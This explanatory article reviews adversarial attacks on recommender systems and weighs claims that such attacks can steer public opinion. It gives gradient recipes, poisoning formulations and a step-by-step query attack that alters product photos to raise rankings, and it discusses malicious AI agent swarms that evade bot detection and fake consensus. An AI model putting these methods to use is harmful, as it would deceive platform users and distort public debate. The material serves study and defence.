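# Adversarial Attacks on Recommender Systems and Their Use in Manipulating Public Opinion

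## What is a recommender system, and how can an input be crafted to mislead one?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each of its users. Shops, film and music services, video platforms and social networks use them because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (Merra, 2021) gives Amazon, Google, Spotify and Netflix as standard examples. Collaborative filtering, the approach that has dominated the field from its beginnings, relies on similarities in taste between users. If many people who bought one book also bought another, the system recommends the second book to people who have bought only the first. Newer systems draw similar inferences with neural networks, which can also use the pictures and words attached to an item.

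Merra points out that some customers, sellers and publishers have strong incentives to behave dishonestly, though designers of recommender systems usually assume they are honest. An adversarial attack on a recommender is an attempt to change its recommendations by giving it crafted inputs, such as an altered picture, a reworded description, fake accounts or fake clicks. A promotion attack is meant to make a chosen item appear in more users' recommendations, and a demotion attack is meant to make it appear in fewer. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) notes that other attackers want to spoil the recommendations for everybody, for instance to drive users away from a competing platform. Anyone hoping to steer public opinion would mostly want promotion and demotion.

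### From billions of items to one feed

No large platform can run an elaborate neural network on every item each time somebody opens the app, so engineers split the work into stages. In the typical pipeline that *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes, candidate generation first retrieves a small subset of possibly relevant items from billions, using methods that need little computation. A ranking stage then scores these candidates with more sophisticated models, which engineers train to favour items that people click on or spend time with. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order for variety, fairness and revenue. According to *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025), the work is split this way because response time is strictly limited, and each stage narrows the set so that the next can use a heavier model.

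Filters around these stages remove duplicates, old posts, posts from accounts the user has blocked, and material that the platform classes as spam or gore. The code that X (2026) published for its main feed filters posts both before and after scoring.

An attacker's item has to pass every stage. If candidate generation leaves it out, it never receives a ranking score, and even a high score is no help if a spam filter then deletes it. Wang (2026), working at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, observes in *UniRec* that the usual practice of tuning each stage separately can lead to inconsistent preferences across stages. A change that lifts an item in one stage may therefore do little for it in the next.

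### Embeddings and the ranking score

To compare a person with a video, a recommender system must represent both in the same form. Neural networks do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a user, an image or a text. The individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning, but the network learns them so that the embeddings of users and the items they tend to like point in similar directions.

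The simplest ranking score is the dot product of the two lists: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results.

s(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

A user might have the embedding (0.8, −0.5, 0.1). For this user, a cooking video with the embedding (0.9, −0.2, 0.3) scores 0.72 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.85, and a football clip with the embedding (−0.1, 0.7, 0.4) scores −0.08 − 0.35 + 0.04 = −0.39, so the system ranks the cooking video first. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

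Candidate generation can work directly on such scores. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System Challenges* (2025) defines it as retrieving every item whose similarity to the user's embedding reaches a threshold. The method is fast because the platform can compute its item embeddings in advance and then only has to search them.

The ranking stage is more complicated. Its network typically predicts how likely the user is to click on, like, share or keep watching each candidate, and the system combines these predictions into one score, with a weight for each action. But the last step inside such a network is usually a weighted sum of features, so the dot product is still a fair model of scoring and useful for showing how an attack works.

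### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misjudges it while a person notices little or no change. The idea is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, traces early demonstrations to 2004 work on fooling linear spam filters. Around 2013, two groups independently found that they could construct such inputs by gradient optimization, and one of them, Szegedy and colleagues, showed that image-recognition networks were easy to fool this way.

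The standard recipe comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each feature of that input (each pixel value, say), the rate at which the loss rises as the feature rises. Engineers normally use gradients to adjust the network. An attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the input:

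x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to x. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε, the size limit. Because no feature moves further than ε, the altered image stays inside a small box around the original, called an ℓ∞ ball. In the best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and a network that had correctly labelled a photograph as a panda labelled the altered version a gibbon.

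For a recommender, the attacker replaces the loss with the ranking score of the target item:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ s(u, x))

A minus sign in place of the plus turns promotion into demotion.

One step is crude when the network's response curves, since the gradient at the starting point is only a local guide. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

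xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where L is again the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection: whenever a step carries a feature outside the permitted box, Π puts it back on the edge. (The steps here climb the loss. The name "descent" survives because climbing a quantity is the same as descending its negative.) To find out how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who has only gradients to work with will not do significantly better by other means, which is an empirical regularity and no proof, but it helped to make the method a standard test of robustness.

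### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose that a user's embedding has 1,000 features with an average absolute value of 0.05, and that an attacker may change each feature of an item by at most 0.01. The best strategy is easy to read off the dot product. Where the user's number is positive, the attacker raises the item's feature by 0.01; where it is negative, the attacker lowers it by 0.01. Each of these changes adds 0.01 times the absolute size of the user's number, on average 0.0005, and because every contribution is positive, none of them cancels another:

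0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general formula for the gain as ε·m·n, where ε is the size of the change to each feature, m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of features. The gain grows with the number of features even though the limit on each change stays fixed. With 10 features, it would have been 0.005, too small to notice in most lists.

Whether raising an item's score by 0.5 gets it recommended depends on the scores of the other candidates. Suppose the item originally scored 2.1, and the user's ten best candidates scored between 2.4 and 2.9. After the change it scores 2.6 and enters the top ten, displacing an unaltered item. If it had started at 1.5, it would have reached only 2.0 and stayed out of the top ten.

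Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If the attacker flipped a coin to choose the direction of each feature's change, about half the changes would help and half would hurt, so the expected gain would be zero. If all the user's numbers had the same size, the typical deviation from zero would be 0.01 × 0.05 × √1,000, or about 0.016, which is about a thirtieth of what the aligned change achieves. As a result, training on random noise gave little protection in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments. An ordinary network for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits, while networks trained on randomly noised digits misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

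The example makes the attack easier than it would be in practice, partly by letting the attacker edit the item's embedding directly. A real attacker edits pixels or words, which a network then turns into an embedding. This is a modest obstacle for images, because the attacker can trace the gradient back through the network to the pixels, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to accumulate as they do in the example. Text is harder because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the attacker must swap whole words and keep the meaning intact.

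The gain of 0.5 also applies to only one user. A change that matches one person's embedding fits another's less well. If the second user's numbers have the same sizes but agree in sign on only 600 of the 1,000 features, the gain falls to 0.1, and if they agree on only 500, it falls to zero. Promoting an item to a large audience thus depends on how similar the users' embeddings are.

### Altering an item or poisoning the model

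The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, which change the model's input when it scores items but leave the model itself unchanged. In data poisoning, the attacker adds false records, such as fake users or clicks, to the training data, and the damage appears once the model has trained on them.

Poisoning is the harder problem mathematically, because the attacker has to anticipate how training will respond. Wang, Gao and colleagues state it as two nested optimizations:

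choose D_M to maximize L_attack(D, D_M, Θ*)

where Θ* minimizes L_rec(f(D, D_M))

D is the genuine data and D_M is the malicious data. The recommender is f, Θ* denotes its parameters after training on both, and L_rec is its ordinary training objective. L_attack measures the attacker's success, for instance how far a target item has risen in the rankings. In practice, the attacker alternates between the two lines by training the model on the mixed data, checking the target item's rank, revising the fake data and training again.

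The routes also differ in scope. An altered product photograph changes only that product's score, while poisoned data can shift the embeddings of users and items the attacker never touched, as when fake users link an obscure item to a popular one.

The boundary between attacking a model's input and attacking its training data is less clear for recommenders than for image classifiers, because a recommender's inputs later become training data. A seller's altered photograph affects scoring at once and may also enter the next round of training. Merra studies crafted product images used in both ways. User behaviour also serves as both input and training data. In a system that scores an item from its content and the viewer's own history, a fake account's likes at first change only what that account sees. They affect real users through training, or through any popularity count that the system also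 uses.

### What the attacker controls and knows

Ordinary participants on a platform control their own content, the accounts they open or buy, and the behaviour of those accounts, but not the model, its code or other people's clicks. Wang, Gao and colleagues list the usual constraints on attackers as the cost of injecting many users, the lack of access to data and model details, and the need to escape detection.

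Attackers' knowledge of the model varies more widely. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data, and can compute the gradients above exactly. Few outsiders ever know this much about a commercial recommender, but Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters.

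Black-box attackers can estimate a gradient by trial and error, and recent methods fool image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. Those methods need the model to quickly return its confidence score, or at least its chosen label. An attacker watching a feed learns less from each trial, because the feed shows the order of items without their scores, and that order also depends on the competing items and the account viewing it.

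The other option is to use a surrogate model that does roughly the same job as the hidden target and that the attacker can inspect. The attacker trains the surrogate, perhaps on the target's observed outputs or similar public data, crafts a white-box attack against it, and submits the result to the real system. This works to the extent that attacks transfer, meaning that an input crafted against one model also misleads another. Vassilev and colleagues report the common explanation that models trained on similar tasks learn overlapping decision boundaries.

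Attacks usually weaken when transferred from one model to another. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their digit classifier with examples crafted on a different, larger network, its error rate was 40.9%, against 89.4% for examples crafted on the classifier itself. The larger network had been trained to resist attacks, which made it an unusual surrogate. Mądry and colleagues also found white-box attacks stronger on small colour photographs, where their hardened network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box and transferred ones. White-box results on recommenders are therefore best read as upper estimates of what an outsider could do with the same method and size limit.

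Real attackers may not use optimization to craft their inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring instead.

### Hit ratio at k

Researchers often score an attack by the hit ratio at k, which is the share of users whose top k recommendations include the target item.

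HR@k = (users with the target item in their top k) ÷ (all users)

Merra reports HR@10, the share of users whose top-ten list includes a given item, on data from the book site LibraryThing and from Yahoo!Movies. If an item appears in the top ten for 20 of 10,000 users before an attack and 300 afterwards, its HR@10 rises from 0.2% to 3%. An author could fairly call this a fifteenfold increase or 280 more users in 10,000, though the two descriptions give rather different impressions.

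Whether an item becomes a hit depends on its starting score as well as the size of the increase. In the example above, an increase of 0.5 produced a hit when the score started at 2.1 but not when it started at 1.5. Researchers sometimes report the change in score separately, as "prediction shift", and a large prediction shift can occur with little change in hit ratio.

A hit means that an item appeared in the recommendation list, whether it ranked first or tenth and whether the user read it, scrolled past it or closed the app before reaching it. A hit in an experiment doesn't guarantee that a live system would show the item, since a laboratory setup may contain only the ranking model, without the candidate generation and filters around it. Much of the hit ratio's appeal is that researchers can compute it from stored data, without human participants. To learn an item's reach, the number of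 real people who are shown it, they need records from the platform. To learn whether it changed anyone's mind, they have to measure opinions, ideally by randomly assigning people to see the item or not and comparing the two groups.

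## What is claimed about steering public opinion this way?

Researchers claim that outsiders can attack a platform's recommender system to bias what some users see, and, more strongly, that they can sway elections or crowds by doing so. Papers that introduce new attacks tend to test something close to the weaker claim and mention the stronger one as motivation.

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, designed fake users whose ratings push a chosen item into other people's recommendations. They write that such attacks "could manipulate Internet opinions", giving the example of an attacker who makes a news recommender constantly show one type of news. Their experiments used film and music data and measured the hit ratio. Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, open with the example of fake accounts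 that promote articles about a political ideology, and remark that an algorithm's choice of news for its users "could end up influencing their beliefs". They tested their method on film ratings. Neither team measured anyone's beliefs, so their results bear only on the weaker claim that attacks can change what people are recommended.

Strong claims about steering public opinion this way come mainly from researchers who study networks and opinion. Verdict, a news site, quotes David Rand of MIT, who co-authored a voting experiment, as saying that the structure of information networks "can really fundamentally influence the outcomes of elections".

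### Four links from a crafted input to a crowd

The strong claim depends on a chain of four links:

1. A crafted input changes the ranking.
2. The new ranking changes what real people see.
3. What they see changes their opinions or behaviour.
4. These individual changes add up to an effect on a crowd or an electorate.

An attack on a recommender system changes votes only if people are recommended the post, see it and are persuaded by it, and it loses people at each step. In an invented example, 10 million voters use a platform, and an attack raises the hit ratio of a post, meaning the share of users who have it in their top ten, from 0.2% to 3%. That is 280,000 more people. If half of them scroll far enough to see the post, and one in 200 of those changes their vote, the attack has moved 700 votes, or 0.007% of the total. A fifteenfold rise in hit ratio can therefore change too few votes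 to decide anything but a very close race.

Researchers can test whether altering an item raises its ranking by submitting altered and unaltered versions and comparing their positions. A laboratory model is enough to show that a method works in principle, but the method fails on a live platform if altered items rank no higher than unaltered ones over many trials.

Reach, the number of real people who see an item, is the right measure of exposure. View counts can mislead because fake accounts may have produced some of the views and a few heavy users may account for most of the rest. An attack that raises the view count but not reach has not increased exposure.

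Testing whether manipulated rankings change people's opinions calls for randomized experiments, and researchers have run them with reordered feeds and with search results that favour one candidate. A null result is evidence against such an influence only if the experiment was large enough to detect an effect that would matter.

The link between persuading individuals and changing collective behavior is the hardest to test, because people influence one another. The total effect can be larger than the sum of the effects on individuals if persuaded people persuade their friends, or smaller if rival campaigns cancel out. To measure it, researchers would have to randomize whole communities rather than individuals and compare the communities' votes or protests, which is expensive and, in a real election, usually not an option. Arguments about this link rely on simulations and small games.

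### Simulated opinions under a nudged feed

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) simulates 100,000 users on a fixed social network. Users have on average four to six friends, depending on the network, and hold one of two opinions, A or B. At each time step, some users become active and post their current opinion to all their friends. Each active user then reads a timeline of at most 20 posts and adopts A or B with probability equal to that opinion's share of the posts. The simulated recommender fills the timeline with friends' posts in one of four ways: at random, oldest first, newest first, or with posts that match the user's current opinion first.

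A population that started evenly split stayed that way under all four methods. When only 20% held A, that share also stayed steady, except in the feed that favoured matching posts, where it fell to between 6% and 9% within 500 steps because many holders of B stopped seeing any posts for A.

Perra and Rocha then added a "nudge", in which the platform replaced a random fraction z of the posts in every timeline with posts for opinion A. With z at 0.1, or two posts in 20, the share of people holding A rose from 20% to a majority within about 100 to 150 steps, and by step 500 almost everyone held it. This happened on every network and with every sorting method they tested.

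A simplified version shows why. Leave out the network, and let p be the share of the population that holds A. A user who reads a nudged timeline then adopts A with probability

p′ = (1 − z)·p + z

The gain, p′ − p, equals z(1 − p), which is positive until everybody holds A. With z = 0.1, the share grows from 20% to 28% after one round of updates, to 35.2% after two, and passes 50% after the fifth. The full simulation is slower, partly because many of its users are active only once in dozens of steps.

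The simulated users have no convictions and no reason to distrust a post, so a steady one-sided push always wins eventually, and z only determines how fast. If a rival pushes B just as hard, the formula becomes p′ = (1 − 2z)·p + z, and p settles at 50% from any starting point. The takeover therefore requires that the manipulator have no equally active opponent.

Perra and Rocha acknowledge several of the omissions. Real friends who drift apart may unfollow each other, some people need repeated exposure before they switch, and a close friend's view may count for more than an acquaintance's. They also suggest that outsiders could deliver the nudge through paid advertising or bots, but in the simulation the platform itself inserts the posts. An outsider would have to fill a tenth of every user's timeline and keep doing so. The model assumes that the ranking and exposure links hold, on a scale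 that no attacker could count on.

*Linking theory and empirics* (2021) reviews such models and reports that personalisation can raise or lower polarisation, depending on how the modeller assumes people form opinions. A simulation can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and which of those assumptions matter. Perra and Rocha found, for instance, that when the nudge was one post in 20, clusters of like-minded friends slowed it down if the feed favoured matching posts. But they had to assume how strongly real people respond.

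### Information gerrymandering

A game with human players avoids that problem. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), by Stewart, Mosleh, Rand and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 2,520 people played such a game. Each game had two parties of 12. For 240 seconds, players could change their voting intention while they watched a live poll of six players. If a party finished with more than 60% of the vote, each of its members received a payoff of 2 and each opponent received 0.5. If neither party did, nobody received anything. Players therefore wanted their own side to win but preferred defeat to deadlock.

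Every player appeared in exactly six polls, so all had the same amount of influence. A party of 12 therefore had 72 places, or three in each of the 24 polls if spread evenly. But if the yellow party has four places in each of 18 polls and none in the other six, 18 players see a yellow majority. The purple party also has 72 places, but 36 of them are in the polls of six players who see only purple voters. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing voting districts so that one party wastes its votes.

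They measure it with a number for each player, the influence assortment:

a = Δ if Δ ≥ ½, and a = −(1 − Δ) otherwise

where Δ is the share of the player's poll that comes from their own party. The influence gap is the average of a in one party minus the average in the other. If all 12 yellow players are among the 18 in the example, each of them has a = ⅔. Six purple players have a = −⅔ and the other six have a = 1, for an average of ⅙. The gap is therefore 0.5, the same as in the experiment's main test.

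When polls were evenly spread, each party won about a quarter of the games and the rest ended in deadlock. With a gap of 0.5, the favoured party averaged 57% of the vote and won more often than its opponent, although the parties were equal in size. Stewart and colleagues then created a gap with six bots that always voted for one party. That party averaged 53% of the vote, a statistically significant shift, but its lead in games won was not significant (P = 0.2). When both parties had bots, every game ended in deadlock.

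The bots come closest to an attack with fake accounts, but they had large advantages. They made up a quarter of the players, the researchers chose where to place them, and the humans had only the polls to go on. The humans also had no views on the issues. They changed their votes tactically to avoid earning nothing, a penalty that voters in a general election don't face. Still, the game shows that who sees whom can tilt a group's decision when everything else is equal. Because Stewart and colleagues compared whole games, this is direct evidence on the crowd link for groups of 24.

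They also measured influence gaps in real networks, including online political discussions before US federal elections. The gaps were about as large as those that shifted the vote by more than 10 percentage points in their model and experiments. They did not measure whether any real votes had moved, so Rand's remark about elections goes beyond the data. An algorithmic feed influences who sees whom, so an attack on one could in principle create an influence gap, but the study involved no recommender and did not test this.

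### Swarms of AI agents

The broadest recent version of the strong claim is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science* with 22 authors, including Rand. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people and platforms in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older bot networks repeat the same message and inflate its engagement until the platform's algorithm promotes it. Detectors catch them because their accounts behave too much alike, so accounts that differ in voice and posting rhythm would be harder to spot.

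Swarms could affect a recommender in two ways. Agents could test many versions of a message and copy the ones that the recommender and its users reward. This would be a black-box attack that uses trial and error instead of gradients. They could also like one another's posts and repeat the same view in many unconnected communities. Readers would conclude that most people agree and, Schroeder and colleagues argue, move towards the supposed norm. They call the result "synthetic consensus". Fake likes can raise a post's ranking and also make its message look popular to whoever sees it.

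Much of this is forecast. The article calls its pathways to harm "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where recommenders and advertising markets reward coordinated messaging. The evidence it cites is narrower: language models that shifted people's beliefs in laboratory studies, deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites, apparently so that language models will train on them.

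Schroeder and colleagues also cite the 2016 Twitter operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency as an example of the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could overcome. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI could plausibly improve the ranking and exposure of such posts. But if the posts failed because seeing them rarely changes anyone's mind, cheaper posts would mostly fail too, and we can't tell from this operation which explanation is right.

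*Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*, by Menczer, describes a network of more than a thousand AI-driven bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams on Twitter. He and his colleagues found it in 2023 because its makers were careless. Political operators have meanwhile turned to real people. *Puppets or partners?*, by Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), describes LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes unique comments for supporters to post from their own accounts and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Detectors that look for fake accounts would miss such a campaign because the accounts are real. However, the client list is not evidence that the comments reached or persuaded people.

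Published replies to the *Science* article have so far been more alarmed than critical. FlowingData (2026) reproduces a passage from *WIRED* that compares "the future this paper imagines" to Russian troll farms on steroids. Jonas Kunst, one of the article's authors, is more careful in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), where he says "We're not predicting outcomes". His co-author Kevin Leyton-Brown expects people to trust unknown voices less, which could strengthen celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to break through, a harm that would not require the bots to persuade anybody.

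The most substantial qualification comes from Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the same researchers, Schroeder and Kunst. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, they find "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of humans and AI to come first. They focus on Africa, where 36% of people used the internet in 2025, which limits how many a swarm could reach directly. They add that those online include many of the journalists, officials and politicians who set the national agenda. A campaign that reached only this group could still matter if they mistook a fabricated consensus for public opinion and repeated it on the radio.

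*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a project that shares authors with the *Science* article, simulates such a campaign from the post to any change in belief. A post counts only if it becomes visible to a simulated civilian who then encounters it. An AI judge assesses the encounter, and a fixed rule determines whether the civilian's belief changes. The researchers compare each run with a matched run without the campaign, in populations of up to 100,000 agents. They say the result doesn't estimate real-world persuasion. Estimating that would require the same comparison with real users, a platform's records of who saw what, and surveys of what they believed afterwards.

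## Can a slightly altered image push an item up the ranking?

In laboratory models, a slightly altered image can push an item up the ranking, sometimes from deep in the catalogue to the top of a user's list. How far the item rises depends on how much the attacker knows about the recommender and how the platform processes the image after upload. All of this evidence comes from rankings that researchers computed from stored data, mostly from shopping sites.

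### Why recommenders use pictures

Collaborative filtering has a cold-start problem: it has no data on a new item, because nobody has clicked on it or bought it yet. But the item's photograph is available immediately, so a visually-aware recommender can compare a new jacket's picture with pictures of clothes the user has bought before. Second-hand marketplaces need this most, since many of their items are unique and sell only once.

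Sellers usually supply the pictures, since a shop with millions of products can hardly photograph them all itself (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021, *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*). Amazon lets sellers upload photos, and YouTube lets creators upload thumbnails. An attacker who sells or posts on such a platform therefore controls one of the ranker's inputs. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, add that a platform could forbid changes to a photo once the item starts to collect clicks, which would leave the launch of a new item as the main opportunity for an attack.

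Most of these recommenders pass the photo through an image encoder, a network that somebody else has trained to classify photographs and often released to the public. The recommender discards the classification and keeps the numbers from the layer just before it, called the features. The encoder in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, ResNet, produces 2,048 of them. VBPR, a recommender that all the early attack studies used as a target, then computes the ranking score as

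s(u, i) = α + β_u + β_i + γ_u · γ_i + θ_u · (E f_i)

Here α is a constant, β_u and β_i are general adjustments for the user and the item, and γ_u · γ_i is the match between user and item that the system has learned from past behaviour. The last term is the visual match, where f_i holds the photo's features, E is a learned matrix that converts them into the recommender's embedding, and θ_u represents the user's visual taste. A seller who changes the photo can change only this term. It matters most for a brand-new item, because there are no clicks from which to learn β_i and γ_i.

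### Finding the right pixels without seeing the model

In Cohen and colleagues' attack, the attacker knows which public encoder the recommender uses, but not E or the user embeddings, or even the design of the rest of the model. The attacker can open accounts, replace the photo of their own item and observe the item's score or rank for those accounts.

Trying out pixel changes directly would take tens of thousands of queries, so Cohen and colleagues split the gradient in two with the chain rule:

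∂s/∂p = ∂s/∂f · ∂f/∂p

where p stands for the pixels and f for the features. The attacker can compute ∂f/∂p, the effect of pixels on features, at home, because the encoder is public. Only ∂s/∂f, the effect of each feature on the score, has to come from the recommender. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker opens an account with the same purchase history as the target user, so that the recommender treats the two alike.
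2. The attacker makes 32 copies of the product photo with tiny random changes, uploads them one after another, and notes how the features and the score differ each time.
3. From these differences, the attacker estimates how strongly each feature affects the score.
4. The attacker traces these effects back through the encoder and moves each pixel by at most 1, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that raises the score.
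5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 from the new photo, up to 20 times.

Step 3 is ordinary algebra. Suppose there were only two features. One copy of the photo changes them by +0.02 and +0.01, and the score rises by 0.001. Another changes them by +0.01 and −0.01, and the score rises by 0.005. Only slopes of 0.2 for the first feature and −0.3 for the second fit both observations, so the attacker should raise the first and lower the second. With 2,048 features and only 32 copies, infinitely many solutions fit, and the method picks the one with the smallest slopes overall. Using 2,048 copies, enough to determine a single solution, made the attack fail, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

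Shops seldom display scores, so a second version of the attack converts the item's rank r in a catalogue of N items into a stand-in score, 1 − r/N. The conversion is crude, but the attacker only needs to know whether the score rises or falls. A third version is for shops that reveal only the top 1% of the ranking. The attacker adds a carefully chosen item to the account's history to bring the target into the visible part of the ranking, then corrects for that item's influence.

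The attack stops at 20 steps because noise became noticeable after that, mostly in the plain white backgrounds of product photos.

### How far the items rose

Cohen and colleagues trained VBPR and a similar model, DeepStyle, on Amazon data for clothing (455,412 items) and electronics (224,852 items). They drew 100 random pairs of a user and an item and attacked each pair separately. With so many items to rank, a random item almost never appeared near the top before the attack. The table gives VBPR's hit ratio at 20 after the attack.

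| What the attacker can observe | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| The item's score | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| The item's rank | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| The rank, if in the top 1% | 0.23 | 0.50 |

An attacker who saw only ranks got a random piece of clothing into the top 20 in about half the attempts, and did almost as well as one who saw scores. Oddly, in electronics the attacker who saw only ranks did better, though not with DeepStyle. The changes had to be well aimed. When Cohen and colleagues replaced the photo with that of the most popular item in the same category, the target rose by thousands of places on average but almost never reached the top 20.

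These hit ratios describe an attack on one known person at a time, with a photo made for that person, whereas a real item shows the same photo to everyone. When Cohen and colleagues tried to promote an item to the general population, their first method failed because a change that raised the score for one account lowered it for many others. They did better by concentrating on accounts that already gave the item a fairly high score. With only the top 1% of the ranking visible, this put the item in the top 20 for about 1.6% of all users. That is the relevant figure for anyone who wants a mass audience, and it is far below 50%, though on a large platform it would still be a lot of people.

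The attack also needs 640 uploads of the same product photo (32 copies at each of 20 steps). In the experiment, the model returned a result for each one immediately. On a real platform, the attacker would have to wait for the system to process each new photo, and a seller who changed a picture hundreds of times would be easy to spot.

### Imitating a popular category or a bestseller

Two other methods avoid the queries by altering the photo so that the model treats it like something already popular. *TAaMR* (Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra, 2020) alters images from a rarely recommended category, such as socks, until the image classifier assigns them to a popular one, such as running shoes. The attacker needs the encoder and must know which categories sell. The method runs a gradient attack on the classifier, in one step or many, and does not directly target any user's ranking score.

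*TAaMR* reports that slightly altered images changed the recommendation lists of two models on two fashion datasets. In *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (2020), an attack that changed each pixel in images of suits by at most 8 roughly quadrupled that category's share of the top 20 places on data from Tradesy.com, a second-hand clothing site. This measures the whole category's exposure, which can rise a lot without any particular item becoming prominent.

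Liu and Larson aim at the ranking itself, in three ways that need progressively less knowledge. Their insider attack uses the embeddings of all users and adjusts the pixels to raise the item's predicted appeal across all of them. Liu and Larson call this scenario unrealistic and include it as an upper bound. The expert attack needs only the encoder and a popular "hook" item, and solves

minimize ‖Φ(X + δ) − Φ(X_hook)‖

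where Φ is the encoder, X the seller's photo, δ the change to it and X_hook the photo of the bestseller. In other words, it makes the seller's shoes look to the encoder like a pair of Levi's 501 jeans while they still look like shoes to a shopper. The semantic attack involves no hidden change at all. The seller pastes a picture of the jeans beside the shoes, with a line of text about matching the two.

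They tested these attacks on 1,000 new items per dataset. An ordinary recommender first selected 1,000 candidates for each user, then they added the new item and a visually aware ranker sorted the list. The results below are for DVBPR, a ranker that trains its own image encoder, on Amazon men's clothing.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Limit on change per pixel | Users with the item in their top 5 |
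|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.1% |
| Semantic | A popular item | None, the change is visible | 1.8% |
| Expert | A popular item and the encoder | 32 | 6.5% |
| Insider | All user embeddings and the encoder | 32 | 72.1% |

The expert attack raised the number of users with a typical item in their top five from about 34 to about 2,200, out of 34,244 in the data. VBPR was less susceptible, and the expert attack reached only 1.5% against it. On the Tradesy data, where the hook was a grey coat that ranked rather low, the expert and semantic attacks sometimes had no effect or slightly lowered the item's ranking.

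A limit of 32 allows visible noise, which Liu and Larson justify by arguing that large shops can't check every picture by hand. Smaller changes were often enough for the insider, but whether an imperceptible change is enough depends on the ranker. Lowering the limit from 32 to 4 reduced the insider's hit ratio at 5 from 36% to 29% on VBPR, and from 70% to 0.5% on DVBPR.

Liu and Larson also tested the category attack in their own experiments. It raised the hit ratio at 5 by at most 1.8 percentage points and slightly lowered it in half the cases. They were comparing a rival method with their own, on a measure the rival was not designed for, but the result makes sense because an item whose image passes for a running shoe still has to compete with all the real running shoes.

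The researchers made their test easier for the attacker by placing the new item among the candidates by hand, so it didn't have to get through candidate generation. They defend this by saying that platforms insert some new items into people's lists so those items can gather clicks. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the item competed with the whole catalogue.

### What weakens the attack

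Platforms compress and resize nearly every image they receive, which can remove small changes to pixels. Liu and Larson tested JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels on 100 items. In five of the six combinations of ranker and dataset, neither treatment returned items promoted by the insider attack to their normal hit ratio, even at strengths that would ruin the photos for shoppers. The expert attack was easier to undo, but the treatments did not undo it reliably.

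Pixel attacks did much worse in a harsher and more realistic test. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated what a short-video platform does to an upload: video compression, rescaling, sometimes cropping, and then JPEG compression. A white-box pixel attack on video covers put the target into the top 500 for 91.5% of the intended audience before this processing and for 0.6% after it. An attacker who designs the pixels to survive the processing might preserve more of the effect, but one who ignores it should expect to lose almost all of it.

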